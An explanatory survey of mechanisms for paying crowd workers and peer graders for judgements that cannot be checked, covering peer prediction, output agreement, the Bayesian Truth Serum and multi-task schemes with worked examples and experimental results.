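# Eliciting expertise from crowd workers when answers cannot be checked and effort can be withheld

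## The problem and the tools used to study it

Information elicitation without verification is a branch of game theory and computer science that studies how to pay people for judgements the payer cannot check. Its usual setting is crowdsourcing, in which a requester sets many small tasks and pays a large, open pool of workers to do them. The requester sees the workers' answers and very little else, so cannot tell how hard they worked or what they knew.

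*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) illustrates the problem by asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Maine's Quoddy Head peninsula is about 3,154 miles from Morocco, while Florida's easternmost point is about 4,085 miles from Western Sahara, according to ScienceAlert's *It's a random question, but which US state is closest to Africa?* Suppose that eight workers write Florida, two write Maine, and the requester does not know the answer. Paying the majority rewards a wrong guess and gives the two who know better a reason to write Florida next time. Paying the minority would not work either, since most unpopular answers, such as Kansas, are unpopular because they are wrong.

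Real surveys contain the same pattern. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, though the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The two groups were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence still produced the wrong answer. If workers are paid for agreeing with others, a worker who knows the capital is Harrisburg but also knows that most people will say yes has an incentive to say yes too.

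The second standing example is peer grading, in which the students of a large course grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length, formatting and grammar. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) observe in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that glancing takes hardly any effort and may reveal nothing about quality. Such surface features are cheap signals, while the judgement that comes from reading is the expensive signal, which the requester wants. Lazy grades need not be random. Kong and Schoenebeck imagine a top student's essay that is impeccably written but contains large conceptual errors, so that everyone who only glances at it errs in the same direction.

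### Two things a worker can withhold

Workers withhold effort when they skip the work needed to get the signal that takes more effort, as the student does by glancing instead of reading. They withhold information when they have the signal but report something else because it pays better, as the geographer does by writing Florida.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, modeled effort as the worker's choice. Earlier work had mostly dealt with people who already held an opinion. A restaurant customer, for example, knows what her meal was like, so the requester only has to give her a reason to review it honestly. A worker who checks images for objectionable content has no opinion until she looks, and she may prefer to call every image clean without looking. In the model, each task has two possible answers. A worker who makes no effort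 is right half the time. Full effort is a burden to her but raises her accuracy to her personal maximum, which the requester need not know.

People can withhold information even when effort is no burden. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a reviewer who believes that most peers will mark nearly every submission acceptable. If he is rewarded only for agreeing with peers, he may write "acceptable" on a paper he thinks is weak. The intended settings include conference peer review and the human comparisons that companies collect to train language models.

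An obvious remedy for both problems is to include tasks whose answers the requester already knows. This can work well where trusted graders exist, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that monitoring every worker would take as much labour as doing all the tasks oneself. They judge that even random checks waste a great deal of effort at the scale that proper incentives require. Screening workers in advance is not enough, because a student may grade only the screening essays carefully. Some tasks also have no known answer to check against. Kong and Schoenebeck's examples are essay grading, where opinions can be very subjective, and a diner's experience of a restaurant, where the answer is particular to the individual.

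### Signals, reports and payment rules

A worker's signal is what she learns about a task, and her report is what she submits. Her strategy gives the probability of each possible report for each possible signal. Before looking at the task, she has a prior, which is her set of beliefs about which signals she and the other workers are likely to receive. Her own signal then shifts those beliefs. For example, a student who finds an essay good will usually think it somewhat more likely that the next reader will too.

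Kong and Schoenebeck define a mechanism as the set of reports that workers may make, together with a function that turns the full list of reports into a payment for each worker. The function takes neither the true answer nor effort as an input. Workers care about their payment minus the cost of their effort. Most of the mechanisms discussed here are forms of peer prediction, which scores a report by its statistical relation to other workers' reports.

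Researchers make different assumptions depending on whether the requester asks a single question or sets many similar tasks. For a single question, they typically assume that workers share a prior, and they often have each worker forecast the others' answers as well as give one. With many tasks, the standard assumption is that each task is an independent draw from the same joint distribution of signals, which the requester need not know. Dasgupta and Ghosh explain how the extra tasks help. With one essay, the requester cannot distinguish two students who read it and wrote "good" from two who write "good" on everything, but can do so with many essays.

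Many results for this setting also assume that a worker applies the same strategy to every task. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) drops this assumption for one payment rule, based on determinant mutual information (DMI). In its model, a worker can base each report on the signals from all the tasks in the batch and choose the reports jointly.

### Grades of guarantee

A small game with invented numbers shows what a mechanism can and cannot guarantee. Two students grade the same essay "good" or "bad", and each earns 10 points if the grades match. Reading the essay takes effort worth 2 points. If both students read it and grade honestly, they match 80% of the time. If one does and the other automatically answers "good", they match 50% of the time. The first student's expected points, after subtracting effort, are as follows.

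| First student's choice | Second student reads | Second student writes "good" unread |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 6 | 3 |
| Writes "good" unread | 5 | 10 |

If the second student reads, the first does best to read as well (6 against 5). Both students reading and reporting honestly is therefore a truthful equilibrium, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. This is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, since each worker reasons from beliefs about signals she cannot see. But both students writing "good" without reading is also an equilibrium, an uninformative one, and it pays both students 10. Gao and colleagues stress that uninformative equilibria always exist under peer prediction, because a worker whose peers all ignore their signals has no reason to use hers.

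A mechanism that cannot eliminate the bad equilibrium can still try to make it pay less. A truthful equilibrium is Pareto-dominant if it pays every worker at least as much as any other equilibrium does. The one in the table is not, because it pays 6 and another equilibrium pays 10. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) sets a related standard, under which honesty by everyone must pay at least as much as any other combination of strategies, and strictly more than any in which somebody ignores the signal. The paper also defines strong truthfulness, which requires honesty to pay strictly more than every other combination except those in which both workers relabel their answers in the same way, for instance by swapping "good" and "bad" throughout.

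The most demanding standard requires honesty to be a dominant strategy, meaning that it maximises a worker's expected pay whatever the others do. A flat fee meets this definition because no report changes the pay. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) excludes flat fees by also requiring honesty to pay strictly more than any strategy other than a relabelling if the worker believes that at least one informative peer is honest. Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 paper uses the definition without this requirement, so a flat fee qualifies, but adds a separate condition about effort.

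That condition is needed because dominance here covers only what a worker reports once she has a signal, not whether she does the reading needed to get one. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, accept that without verification it is too much to ask a worker to invest effort when she believes that nobody else does. Her careful report would have nothing to correlate with. Comparing her report with a trusted grade removes the dependence on other workers, and Gao and colleagues show that making the effort and reporting honestly can then be a dominant strategy.

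All these definitions compare expected payments, so they assume that a worker values each extra point equally. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, object that this assumption fails for a student who cares about a letter grade or a worker paid a bonus above some cutoff. Their stronger guarantee is that, if the peer is honest, honesty gives a worker at least as high a chance of reaching every score threshold as any other strategy. Honesty is then optimal for anyone who prefers more points to fewer.

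### Scoring a forecast

Several mechanisms ask workers for probabilities, and these need a payment rule of their own. A scoring rule pays according to the forecast and what then happens. It is proper if a forecaster maximises the expected score by stating her actual beliefs, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952. The logarithmic rule is the one that recurs in this literature. If q is the forecast and x the outcome,

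L(x, q) = ln q(x).

Suppose a worker thinks there is a 70% chance that another worker will answer Florida. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611. Reporting 90% lowers it to −0.765, and reporting 50% lowers it to −0.693. The scores are negative, but adding a constant doesn't change the incentives. A rule that simply pays the probability placed on what happened is improper, because an honest report would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a false claim of certainty would earn 0.70.

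The outcome in this example is another worker's answer, which the requester does see. Scoring rules are usable without the truth for that reason.

### Measuring what two workers' signals share

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity tells about another. Write P(x, y) for the probability that one worker's signal is x and another's is y, and P(x) and P(y) for the separate probabilities. If the signals were independent, P(x, y) would equal P(x)P(y) everywhere. Mutual information measures the distance between the two. In Shannon's form it is

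I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × ln( P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ),

with the sum running over all pairs of signals. The total-variation form just adds up the gaps:

TV(X; Y) = Σ | P(x, y) − P(x)P(y) |.

These measures can be tested on the essay model in Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 paper. Half the essays are good, and a careful reader approves of a good one with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Two readers both approve with probability 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29. Both disapprove with the same probability, and each of the two ways to disagree has probability 0.21. If the readers' judgments were independent, all four probabilities would be 0.25. The four gaps of 0.04 add up to a total-variation figure of 0.16, and Shannon's formula gives 0.0129.

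The second number, the mutual information, is the expected gain in logarithmic score from reading the essay. A student who has not read it forecasts the other reader's verdict at 50–50 and expects a score of −0.6931. A student who has read it gives a 58% chance that the other reader's verdict matches her own and expects −0.6803, a gain of 0.0129.

In the same model, half the essays are well written, and a student judges writing quality correctly 90% of the time. Half the essays are long, and every student judges length correctly.

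| What both students judge | Chance that they agree | Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 0.0129 | 0.16 |
| Writing | 82% | 0.2218 | 0.64 |
| Length | 100% | 0.6931 | 1.00 |

The cheapest judgement has the highest figures, which is the root of the objection that Gao and colleagues raised against peer prediction.

Conditional mutual information measures what X tells about Y beyond what some third quantity Z already tells. One computes the mutual information separately for each value of Z and averages:

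I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(z) × I(X; Y | Z = z).

The total-variation form works the same way. Suppose the requester already knows whether each essay is well written. In Kong and Schoenebeck's model, four-fifths of the well-written essays are good, compared with one-fifth of the badly written ones. Among the well-written essays, two readers both approve with probability 0.41, whereas independence would give 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384. Computing the other cells, and doing the same for the badly written essays, gives a conditional mutual information of 0.0059, less than half of the original 0.0129. The rest of the information the two readers shared was already contained in the writing quality. For judgements of length, conditioning on the actual length reduces the mutual information from 0.6931 to zero.

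### Why garbling a signal cannot help

Suppose a worker replaces her signal X with some altered version M(X), perhaps with the help of a coin. Researchers call this garbling, and every reporting strategy is a garbling of some kind, honesty being the one that changes nothing. The data-processing inequality is

MI(M(X); Y) ≤ MI(X; Y),

where MI can be either form above. In words, nothing a worker does to her own signal can make it tell more about somebody else's. She can blur the connection between the two, but she has no material from which to strengthen it.

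The proof for the total-variation form is short. Let d(x, y) be the gap P(x, y) − P(x)P(y). After garbling, the gap at a report r is the weighted sum Σ M(r | x) d(x, y) over x. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and for each x the weights M(r | x) add up to one over all reports, so garbling cannot increase the total absolute gap. It can reduce the total because positive and negative gaps can partly cancel.

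If the reader in the earlier example reports "good" whenever she approves and tosses a coin whenever she does not, every gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 and the total falls from 0.16 to 0.08. If she always writes "good", the total falls to zero. If she swaps the two labels throughout, it stays at 0.16, because a consistent swap loses no information. Kong and Schoenebeck prove in the 2016 paper that no truthful mechanism that lacks the prior can always pay strictly more for honesty than for relabelling.

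The inequality assumes that, given X, the altered report is independent of Y. A student who learns her partner's grade before handing in her own can raise the mutual information to its maximum by copying it. The inequality also compares the altered report only with a report of everything the worker observed. If a student knows both the length and the quality of an essay but may report only one, the inequality does not guarantee that quality is the better choice.

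With those limits, Kong and Schoenebeck use the inequality to show that honest reporting is a dominant strategy if each worker's expected pay equals the mutual information between her report and a peer's. The requester sees only the reports and does not know the joint distribution in the formulas. Paying an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average, would be enough, but for Shannon's form no such estimate exists from any fixed number of tasks. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove that among all measures that satisfy the inequality and equal zero for independent reports, only the one that is always zero can be estimated without bias from three or fewer pairs of reports.

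## Paying workers for agreeing on a single question

A requester with a single question gets one answer from each worker, which is too little to estimate how closely the workers' signals are related. The simplest scheme still available is output agreement, which pairs each worker with another at random and pays if their answers match. The best-known example is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish built in 2004. Two strangers see the same picture and type words, and they score when both have typed the same one. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) reports that the game has collected labels for more than a hundred million images. The paper defines output agreement more broadly, as any scheme in which pay falls as two answers grow further apart. For instance, a requester could have two people transcribe the same recording and pay them more when fewer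 edits separate their transcripts.

Suppose a worker earns $1 if her answer matches another worker's. A geographer knows that Maine is the state closest to Africa, but she expects 70% of the other workers to write Florida, 20% to write Maine, and the rest to write something else. She would earn 70 cents on average by writing Florida and 20 cents by writing Maine. Output agreement discourages effort for the same reason. A worker with the same expectations will write Florida without looking at a map, and will still write Florida if a map shows her that the answer is Maine, so looking does not raise her pay.

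Players of the ESP Game face the same choice. In Waggoner and Chen's example, a player recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because the partner may not know the species. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, Lehmann (2024) calls such games "disguised guessing games" about majority opinion. The exception is a worker who gives her own answer because she overestimates how many people share it. For example, a geographer who wrongly believed that most people know about Maine would write Maine.

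### What agreement can elicit

Waggoner and Chen show that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both workers give the best answer that their common knowledge supports. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If both workers can always tell dogs from other animals but only one can recognise a dachshund, then "dog" is common knowledge and "dachshund" is not. Workers who both answer from common knowledge always give identical answers, so either would earn less by answering differently. This holds for any question and whatever each worker knows. For pictures that nearly everyone can name, the common-knowledge answer may be all the requester needs.

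Sensible workers may not reach that equilibrium, even though it exists. Waggoner and Chen describe a case with three possible situations. In one, with probability 0.40, the right answer is A. In the other two, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, it is B. Amanda always knows the right answer but cannot tell the two B situations apart. Ben recognises only the situation with probability 0.25. Otherwise he considers A slightly more likely than B, so he writes A if he is honest.

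Now suppose Amanda sees that the answer is B. There is a 58% chance (0.35 out of 0.60) that Ben has not recognised the situation and will write A, so she writes A as well. She therefore writes A in every situation, and once Ben works this out, so does he. In the situation with probability 0.25, both know that the answer is B but write A. Common knowledge alone would have favoured B, which is right 60% of the time. This problem arises when the question asks for the most likely value or the median. If it asks for an average, and pay falls with the squared distance between the answers, Waggoner and Chen prove that such reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer.

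A more sophisticated payment rule cannot guarantee anything better in general. To prove this, Waggoner and Chen consider one worker who knows something about the question while everyone else knows nothing. Because the others' answers cannot vary with a fact they have not observed, she faces the same distribution of answers whatever she has seen. A report that maximises her pay in one case therefore maximises it in every case. The requester can pay her a flat fee and hope she is honest, but cannot ensure that she earns strictly more by being honest. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, an earlier version of the work, Waggoner and Chen (2013) identify expert knowledge as the exact source of the difficulty.

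The impossibility applies to mechanisms that must work for every possible pattern of knowledge, so a requester can avoid it by ruling some patterns out. In *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, Zhang and Chen (2014) find the least that a requester has to assume in order to elicit signals. Their condition, stochastic relevance, is that each signal a worker might receive must lead her to a different forecast of the other workers' signals. The geographer meets it if knowing about Maine makes her expect more Maine answers than a Florida guesser would, even if she doesn't expect Maine to be the most common answer.

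### Peer prediction with a known prior

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, turned that difference in forecasts into a payment rule. They called it peer prediction, a name later applied to the whole family of such methods. Before asking anything, the requester works out how a worker with each possible signal would forecast a peer's report. The worker then reports only her signal. The requester pays her by using a proper scoring rule to score the forecast for the reported signal against the peer's actual report.

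Suppose the requester knows that workers hold the following beliefs.

| Worker's own signal | Peer says Maine | Peer says Florida | Peer says something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| Florida | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The requester scores the top row if the geographer reports Maine and the bottom row if she reports Florida. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects −0.594 from reporting Maine and −0.741 from reporting Florida. She still thinks her peer will probably write Florida, in which case reporting Maine scores slightly worse than reporting Florida (−0.25 against −0.11). But if the peer writes Maine, reporting Maine scores far better (−1.61 against −3.00), and the chance of this larger gain outweighs the small loss. A worker who believes the answer is Florida also does best by saying so, since she expects −0.394 from reporting Florida and −0.500 from reporting Maine.

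Miller and his co-authors also point out that the requester can scale up the payments until they compensate for the effort. In the essay model from the previous section, the two verdicts are equally likely, so the rule reduces to one payment for a match and a lower one for a mismatch. Two careful readers match 58% of the time, while a student who grades without reading matches a careful reader 50% of the time. Reading therefore raises the chance of a match by only 8 percentage points. If reading takes effort worth 2 points, a match has to earn at least 25 points more than a mismatch. As in the earlier grading game, this works only if the other student reads.

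The scheme requires all workers to share one prior, and the requester to know both that prior and how each signal changes it. A journal editor, for example, would have to know what share of submissions is good, how often referees like good papers, and how often they like bad ones. Lehmann considers such assumptions unlikely to hold in most real applications.

Constant answers are also an equilibrium. If everyone else writes Florida whatever they believe, a worker scores −0.11 by writing Florida and −0.25 by writing Maine, so she writes Florida too. All of them then score higher than either the geographer or the Florida believer would if everyone were honest. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the truthful equilibrium usually does not have the highest expected payoff. A requester cannot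 eliminate constant-answer equilibria entirely. Waggoner and Chen prove that equilibria of this kind exist in every mechanism with a finite list of possible reports, because the game that remains when all workers ignore their signals always has an equilibrium.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec, one of the researchers behind the Philadelphia question, published a scheme in 2004 that does not require the requester to know the prior. The Bayesian Truth Serum asks each worker for an answer and also for a forecast of how everyone else will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the workers collectively predicted. (Prelec and colleagues later used a similar comparison to choose the correct answer, which is a separate problem from paying for it.)

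A worker's score has two parts. Let x_k be the share of workers who give answer k, and let y_k be the geometric mean of their forecasts for that share, which is the average taken on a logarithmic scale. A worker who gives answer k receives an information score of

ln( x_k / y_k ).

She also receives a prediction score for her own forecasts p_j, which is

α × Σ x_j × ln( p_j / x_j ),

where the sum runs over all answers and α is a positive weight chosen by the requester. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

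Suppose 20% of the workers write Maine, and they forecast 20% for Maine and 78% for Florida. The other 80% write Florida, and they forecast 5% for Maine and 90% for Florida. The collective forecasts are about 6.6% for Maine and 87.5% for Florida.

| Answer | Actual share | Collective forecast | Information score | Prediction score (α = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 20% | 6.6% | +1.11 | −0.02 | +1.09 |
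| Florida | 80% | 87.5% | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.27 |

The minority earns far more than the majority, even though the requester still doesn't know which state is closest to Africa. A geographer can expect this before she sees anyone's answers. Her own knowledge is evidence that other people know about Maine too, and workers without that evidence will forecast a lower share for Maine than she does. She therefore expects Maine's actual share to exceed the collective forecast. An unpopular guess such as Kansas has no such advantage unless more people choose it than the workers collectively forecast.

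With α = 1, the workers' scores always add up to zero, as they do in the table (0.2 × 1.09 and 0.8 × −0.27 cancel out). If everyone writes Florida and forecasts that everyone will, each worker also scores zero. A crowd that takes the trouble to study the map and reports honestly therefore earns no more in total than a crowd that copies out one answer. A smaller α gives honest workers a positive average score, up to 0.15 per worker in this example. Lehmann notes that the truth serum still has untruthful equilibria that pay at least as much as honesty.

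The proof that honesty is an equilibrium rests on several assumptions. Workers must share a common prior, so that two people with the same signal make the same forecast. Given the true state of the world, their signals must be independent draws from one distribution. There must also be very many workers, so that the observed shares are reliable. Zhang and Chen add that the number needed depends on the prior, which the requester does not know. The theorem also assumes that workers already have their signals, so it covers withheld information but not withheld effort. Lehmann says that users of the scheme could check from the forecasts whether priors agree, but found no study that reported doing so. Judging from published data sets, priors often differ widely.

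In 2012, Witkowski and Parkes introduced a "robust" version for questions with two possible answers, which works with as few as three people instead of a large crowd. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each judge an essay and forecast the chance that another reader will approve of it. To score Ann's verdict, the requester takes Bob's forecast and raises it if Ann approves or lowers it by the same amount if she disapproves. The shift is the largest that keeps both possible results between 0 and 100%. The requester then scores the shifted forecast against Carol's verdict by squared error.

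When Bob approves in the essay model, he forecasts a 58% chance that Carol will approve too. Ann's report raises that forecast to 100% if she says she approves and lowers it to 16% if she says she doesn't. If Ann did like the essay, the true chance that Carol approves is 64%, which is closer to 100%. If Ann disliked it, the chance is 50%, which is closer to 16%. Her honest verdict therefore gives the smaller expected error in both cases, and the same holds if Bob disapproves. The requester doesn't need to know the prior, because Bob's forecast provides a reference point that Ann's signal moves up or down.

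Radanovic and Faltings extended the small-group version to more than two answers in 2013, but their version needs a further assumption. A worker must think a peer is more likely to have received a given signal when she received it herself than when she received any other. The beliefs in the Maine and Florida table satisfy this. Zhang and Chen's mechanism needs a weaker condition, only slightly more restrictive than stochastic relevance, and also works for small groups without knowledge of the prior. They do not consider effort and take workers' information as given.

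### What people do when paid this way

In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction (*Trick or Treat*). They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits one of two houses, each equally likely. At one house 20% of the sweets are M&M's, and at the other 70% are; the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays according to what all the children claim. Workers who passed a quiz on the rules played 20 or 30 rounds in groups of three or four. They saw a summary of the others' past claims but could not talk to one another. They earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

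The researchers tried four reward rules, each in just over 100 games.

| Reward rule | Honesty by all pays | Identical claims pay | Games settling on constant claims | Games settling on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Three players, both sweets pay alike | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, identical claims unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% | none |
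| Four players, identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the rule that favoured M&M's, a third of the players claimed M&M's from start to finish and another third switched to doing so. When both sweets paid the same, players converged on gummy bears, the kind a child was slightly more likely to receive (55%), and some said in the exit survey that they had done this on purpose. The four-player rules stopped people from coordinating on one answer but did not make them honest. When identical claims were unstable, more than half of the players chose their claims almost at random. In a fifth condition, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds told the truth in every round.

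These results are evidence against the idea that players naturally settle on the honest equilibrium. They are much weaker evidence about effort, because the players already had the sweet in hand and reporting it took no work. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks in which honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. Flat pay would certainly do worse in those tasks than it did in the experiment, since it gives nobody a reason to do the work. But the extra effort also makes it more tempting to give the same answer every time under peer prediction, and the experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

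An experiment that Shaw, Horton and Chen published in 2011 had more favourable results. They hired online workers to analyse content and compared a range of social and financial incentives. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. The Bayesian Truth Serum and a penalty for disagreement clearly worked best. These workers had to examine the material to answer, so their better accuracy may well reflect extra effort, though accuracy alone does not distinguish effort from honesty. In 2012 John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in an anonymous survey that asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. The truth-serum group admitted to more of them than the control group. The psychologists already knew what they had done, so this result concerns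 only their honesty.

Lehmann objects that in most tests of the truth serum, researchers tell participants that honest answers will maximise their pay but don't explain the scoring. Such a trial measures the effect of that statement, which a requester could make without computing any scores. The statement is also not strictly true, because honesty maximises pay only if the other participants are honest and the model's assumptions hold. Lehmann calls the practice the "intimidation method" and concludes that it improves accuracy slightly but reliably.

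Some of the effects were large. In 2013 Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included made-up ones. Participants who heard the truth-serum statement claimed to recognise fewer, and the statement almost cancelled the effect of paying them for every item they claimed. In another of their experiments, people giving real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% if they heard the statement. Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect in 2010, when they asked students to vote on donating to a public good. Support was 40% in real votes, 81% in hypothetical ones, and 66% in hypothetical ones with the statement. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments did test the scoring itself. Participants who saw their scores after each question, with no statement about honesty, claimed fewer made-up items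 as the survey went on.

Registered reports, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, have been less favorable to the truth serum. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated one of Schoenegger's earlier experiments, in which the truth serum had changed people's answers on rating scales. They found no significant difference from a group without the incentive, though their sample was not large enough to rule out small effects.

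Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, randomly assigned 877 people to the truth serum, to the truth serum with half of the possible bonus paid midway, or to a control group with ordinary pay. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". The truth-serum groups agreed less than the control group, although the researchers had expected honesty to increase agreement. On a scale from 10 to 50, the truth-serum groups averaged 23.1 and 22.9 and the control group 25.0, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Paying part of the bonus early, which was meant to build trust in the payments, made no significant difference.

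The result is hard to interpret because nobody knows what these people really thought. The truth-serum groups may have tried harder to look good, or they may have thought more carefully and rejected statements they would otherwise have accepted. The time they took is the only evidence on effort, and it is weak. People with the plain truth serum spent longer than the control group on the first half of the survey, but the difference was not significant in the second half or overall. The group with the early bonus was no slower than the control group in either half.

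Two other experiments examined effort more directly. In 2021 Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 online participants ten forecasting tasks. They paid one group a flat amount, one for accuracy, and one for coming close to the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually good forecasts. Lehmann reports that participants paid to match the superforecasters were more accurate than those on flat pay. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy. But the superforecasters were themselves paid for being right, so the requester had in effect supplied a trusted reference, which ordinary workers don't have when they must match one another.

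In 2022, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee presented a version of the Bayesian market that fits the crowdsourcing problem more closely. In this market, each participant bets on whether the share of people who say yes will be above or below a price set by the requester. If the price is well chosen, people with a "yes" signal expect the share to be above it and those with a "no" signal expect it to be below, so each bet reveals the participant's signal.

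The participants had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one. They could draw a marble from the true box to improve their guess, but only after doing an extra unpaid task. The researchers explained the payments in full and did not tell anyone that honesty was best. People in the market group did the extra task significantly more often than people on a flat fee, but less often than people who were paid for guessing the right box. According to Lehmann's reconstruction from the published results, those who did the extra task also guessed more accurately. The experiment shows that payments based only on other people's answers can motivate people to put in effort, at least when a marble from the box is the only thing they can learn from and agree on.

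## Making effort pay by comparing answers across many tasks

Two students who write "good" on every essay always match, so paying for matches alone rewards them well for no effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism instead pays students for how much more often their grades match on the same essay than when one student's grade for one essay is compared with the other's grade for a different essay. This difference is zero for students who always write "good" but positive for careful readers, who match more often on the same essay.

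In their model, a worker decides separately for each task whether to make an effort and what to report. Without effort, she is right only half the time.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

Suppose Ann and Bob both grade essay 1, Ann alone grades essay 2, and Bob alone grades essay 3. Ann earns 1 if the two grades for essay 1 match, and loses 1 if her grade for essay 2 matches Bob's for essay 3. The requester can also base the penalty on more essays, using how often each grader writes "good" to calculate how often their grades would match by chance. The expected score stays the same.

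Suppose that half the essays are good and that each student, if they read, is right 80% of the time. They match on the same essay if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. On different essays they match half the time. The expected score is therefore 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

| Ann | Bob | Match on same essay | Match on different essays | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
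| Reads, honest | Reads, honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always "good" | Always "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "Good" at random, 90% of the time | "Good" at random, 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Always "good" | Reads, honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads, reports the opposite | Reads, honest | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |

If both students read and both report the opposite, they earn 0.18 again. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and risky, since it pays no more than honesty.

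For accuracies p and q, the expected score of two honest students is

2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) × P(good) × P(bad).

(The paper's closed form lacks the factor of 2, but the paper derives it from an unfactored expression that gives 0.18.) Ann's reward for reading thus depends on how well Bob reads. If he is right only 60% of the time, her score falls to 0.06.

The score also shrinks when nearly all the answers are the same. If 90% of the essays are good, two careful students earn 0.065 instead of 0.18. Rewarding plain agreement would still be worse, because a student would earn less by reading the essays. She would match a careful peer 68% of the time if she read them and 74% of the time if she always wrote "good". With the subtraction, always writing "good" earns her nothing.

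### How large the payments must be

The requester multiplies every score by a factor β. If reading an essay takes effort worth c points, a careful student gains 0.18β − c on average and a student who doesn't read gains nothing. Students are therefore better off reading only if β exceeds c/0.18, or about 5.6c. If c is 2, β must be above 11.1.

At that factor, a student can gain 11.1 points, gain nothing, or lose 11.1 points on a single essay, though careful work earns an average of only 2. To rule out losses, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score before scaling. This raises every student's average by 11.1 points per essay, so a student who reads nothing earns 11.1 and a careful one 13.1.

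In the essay model from the earlier sections, readers are right 70% of the time, so the score is 0.08 and β must exceed 25. Peer prediction with a known prior needed the same 25-point bonus for a match. So when both verdicts are equally common, the subtraction doesn't reduce the bonus needed to reward effort. Its benefit is that students earn less by all giving the same answer.

The requester has to choose β without knowing the cost of effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose a series of trials with rising rewards to find the reward at which people start doing accurate work.

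### Why honest effort is an equilibrium

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to exert full effort and report honestly, even if workers differ in ability and can slack off on selected tasks. With two possible verdicts, any reporting strategy is a mixture of four rules: report the verdict honestly, report the opposite, always write "good", or always write "bad". A mixture's expected score is a weighted average of the four rules' expected scores, so it is enough to compare those. A constant answer matches a peer equally often on the same task and on different tasks, so its expected score is zero. If peers are honest, reporting the opposite has a negative expected score, and reporting honestly has a positive one that rises with accuracy. A large enough β then makes the effort worthwhile.

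The result requires a balanced assignment of tasks, in which each of a worker's answers counts as often in the subtracted term as in the matching term. Otherwise she would again be paid mainly for matching on some answers, and could profit by guessing the popular answer. She must also be unable to tell which tasks her peers are likely to be weaker on, which the requester can ensure by assigning workers at random.

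A second theorem is that no worker earns more in any other equilibrium, as long as workers have no reason to treat one task differently from another. Everyone guessing is still an equilibrium, but it pays nothing.

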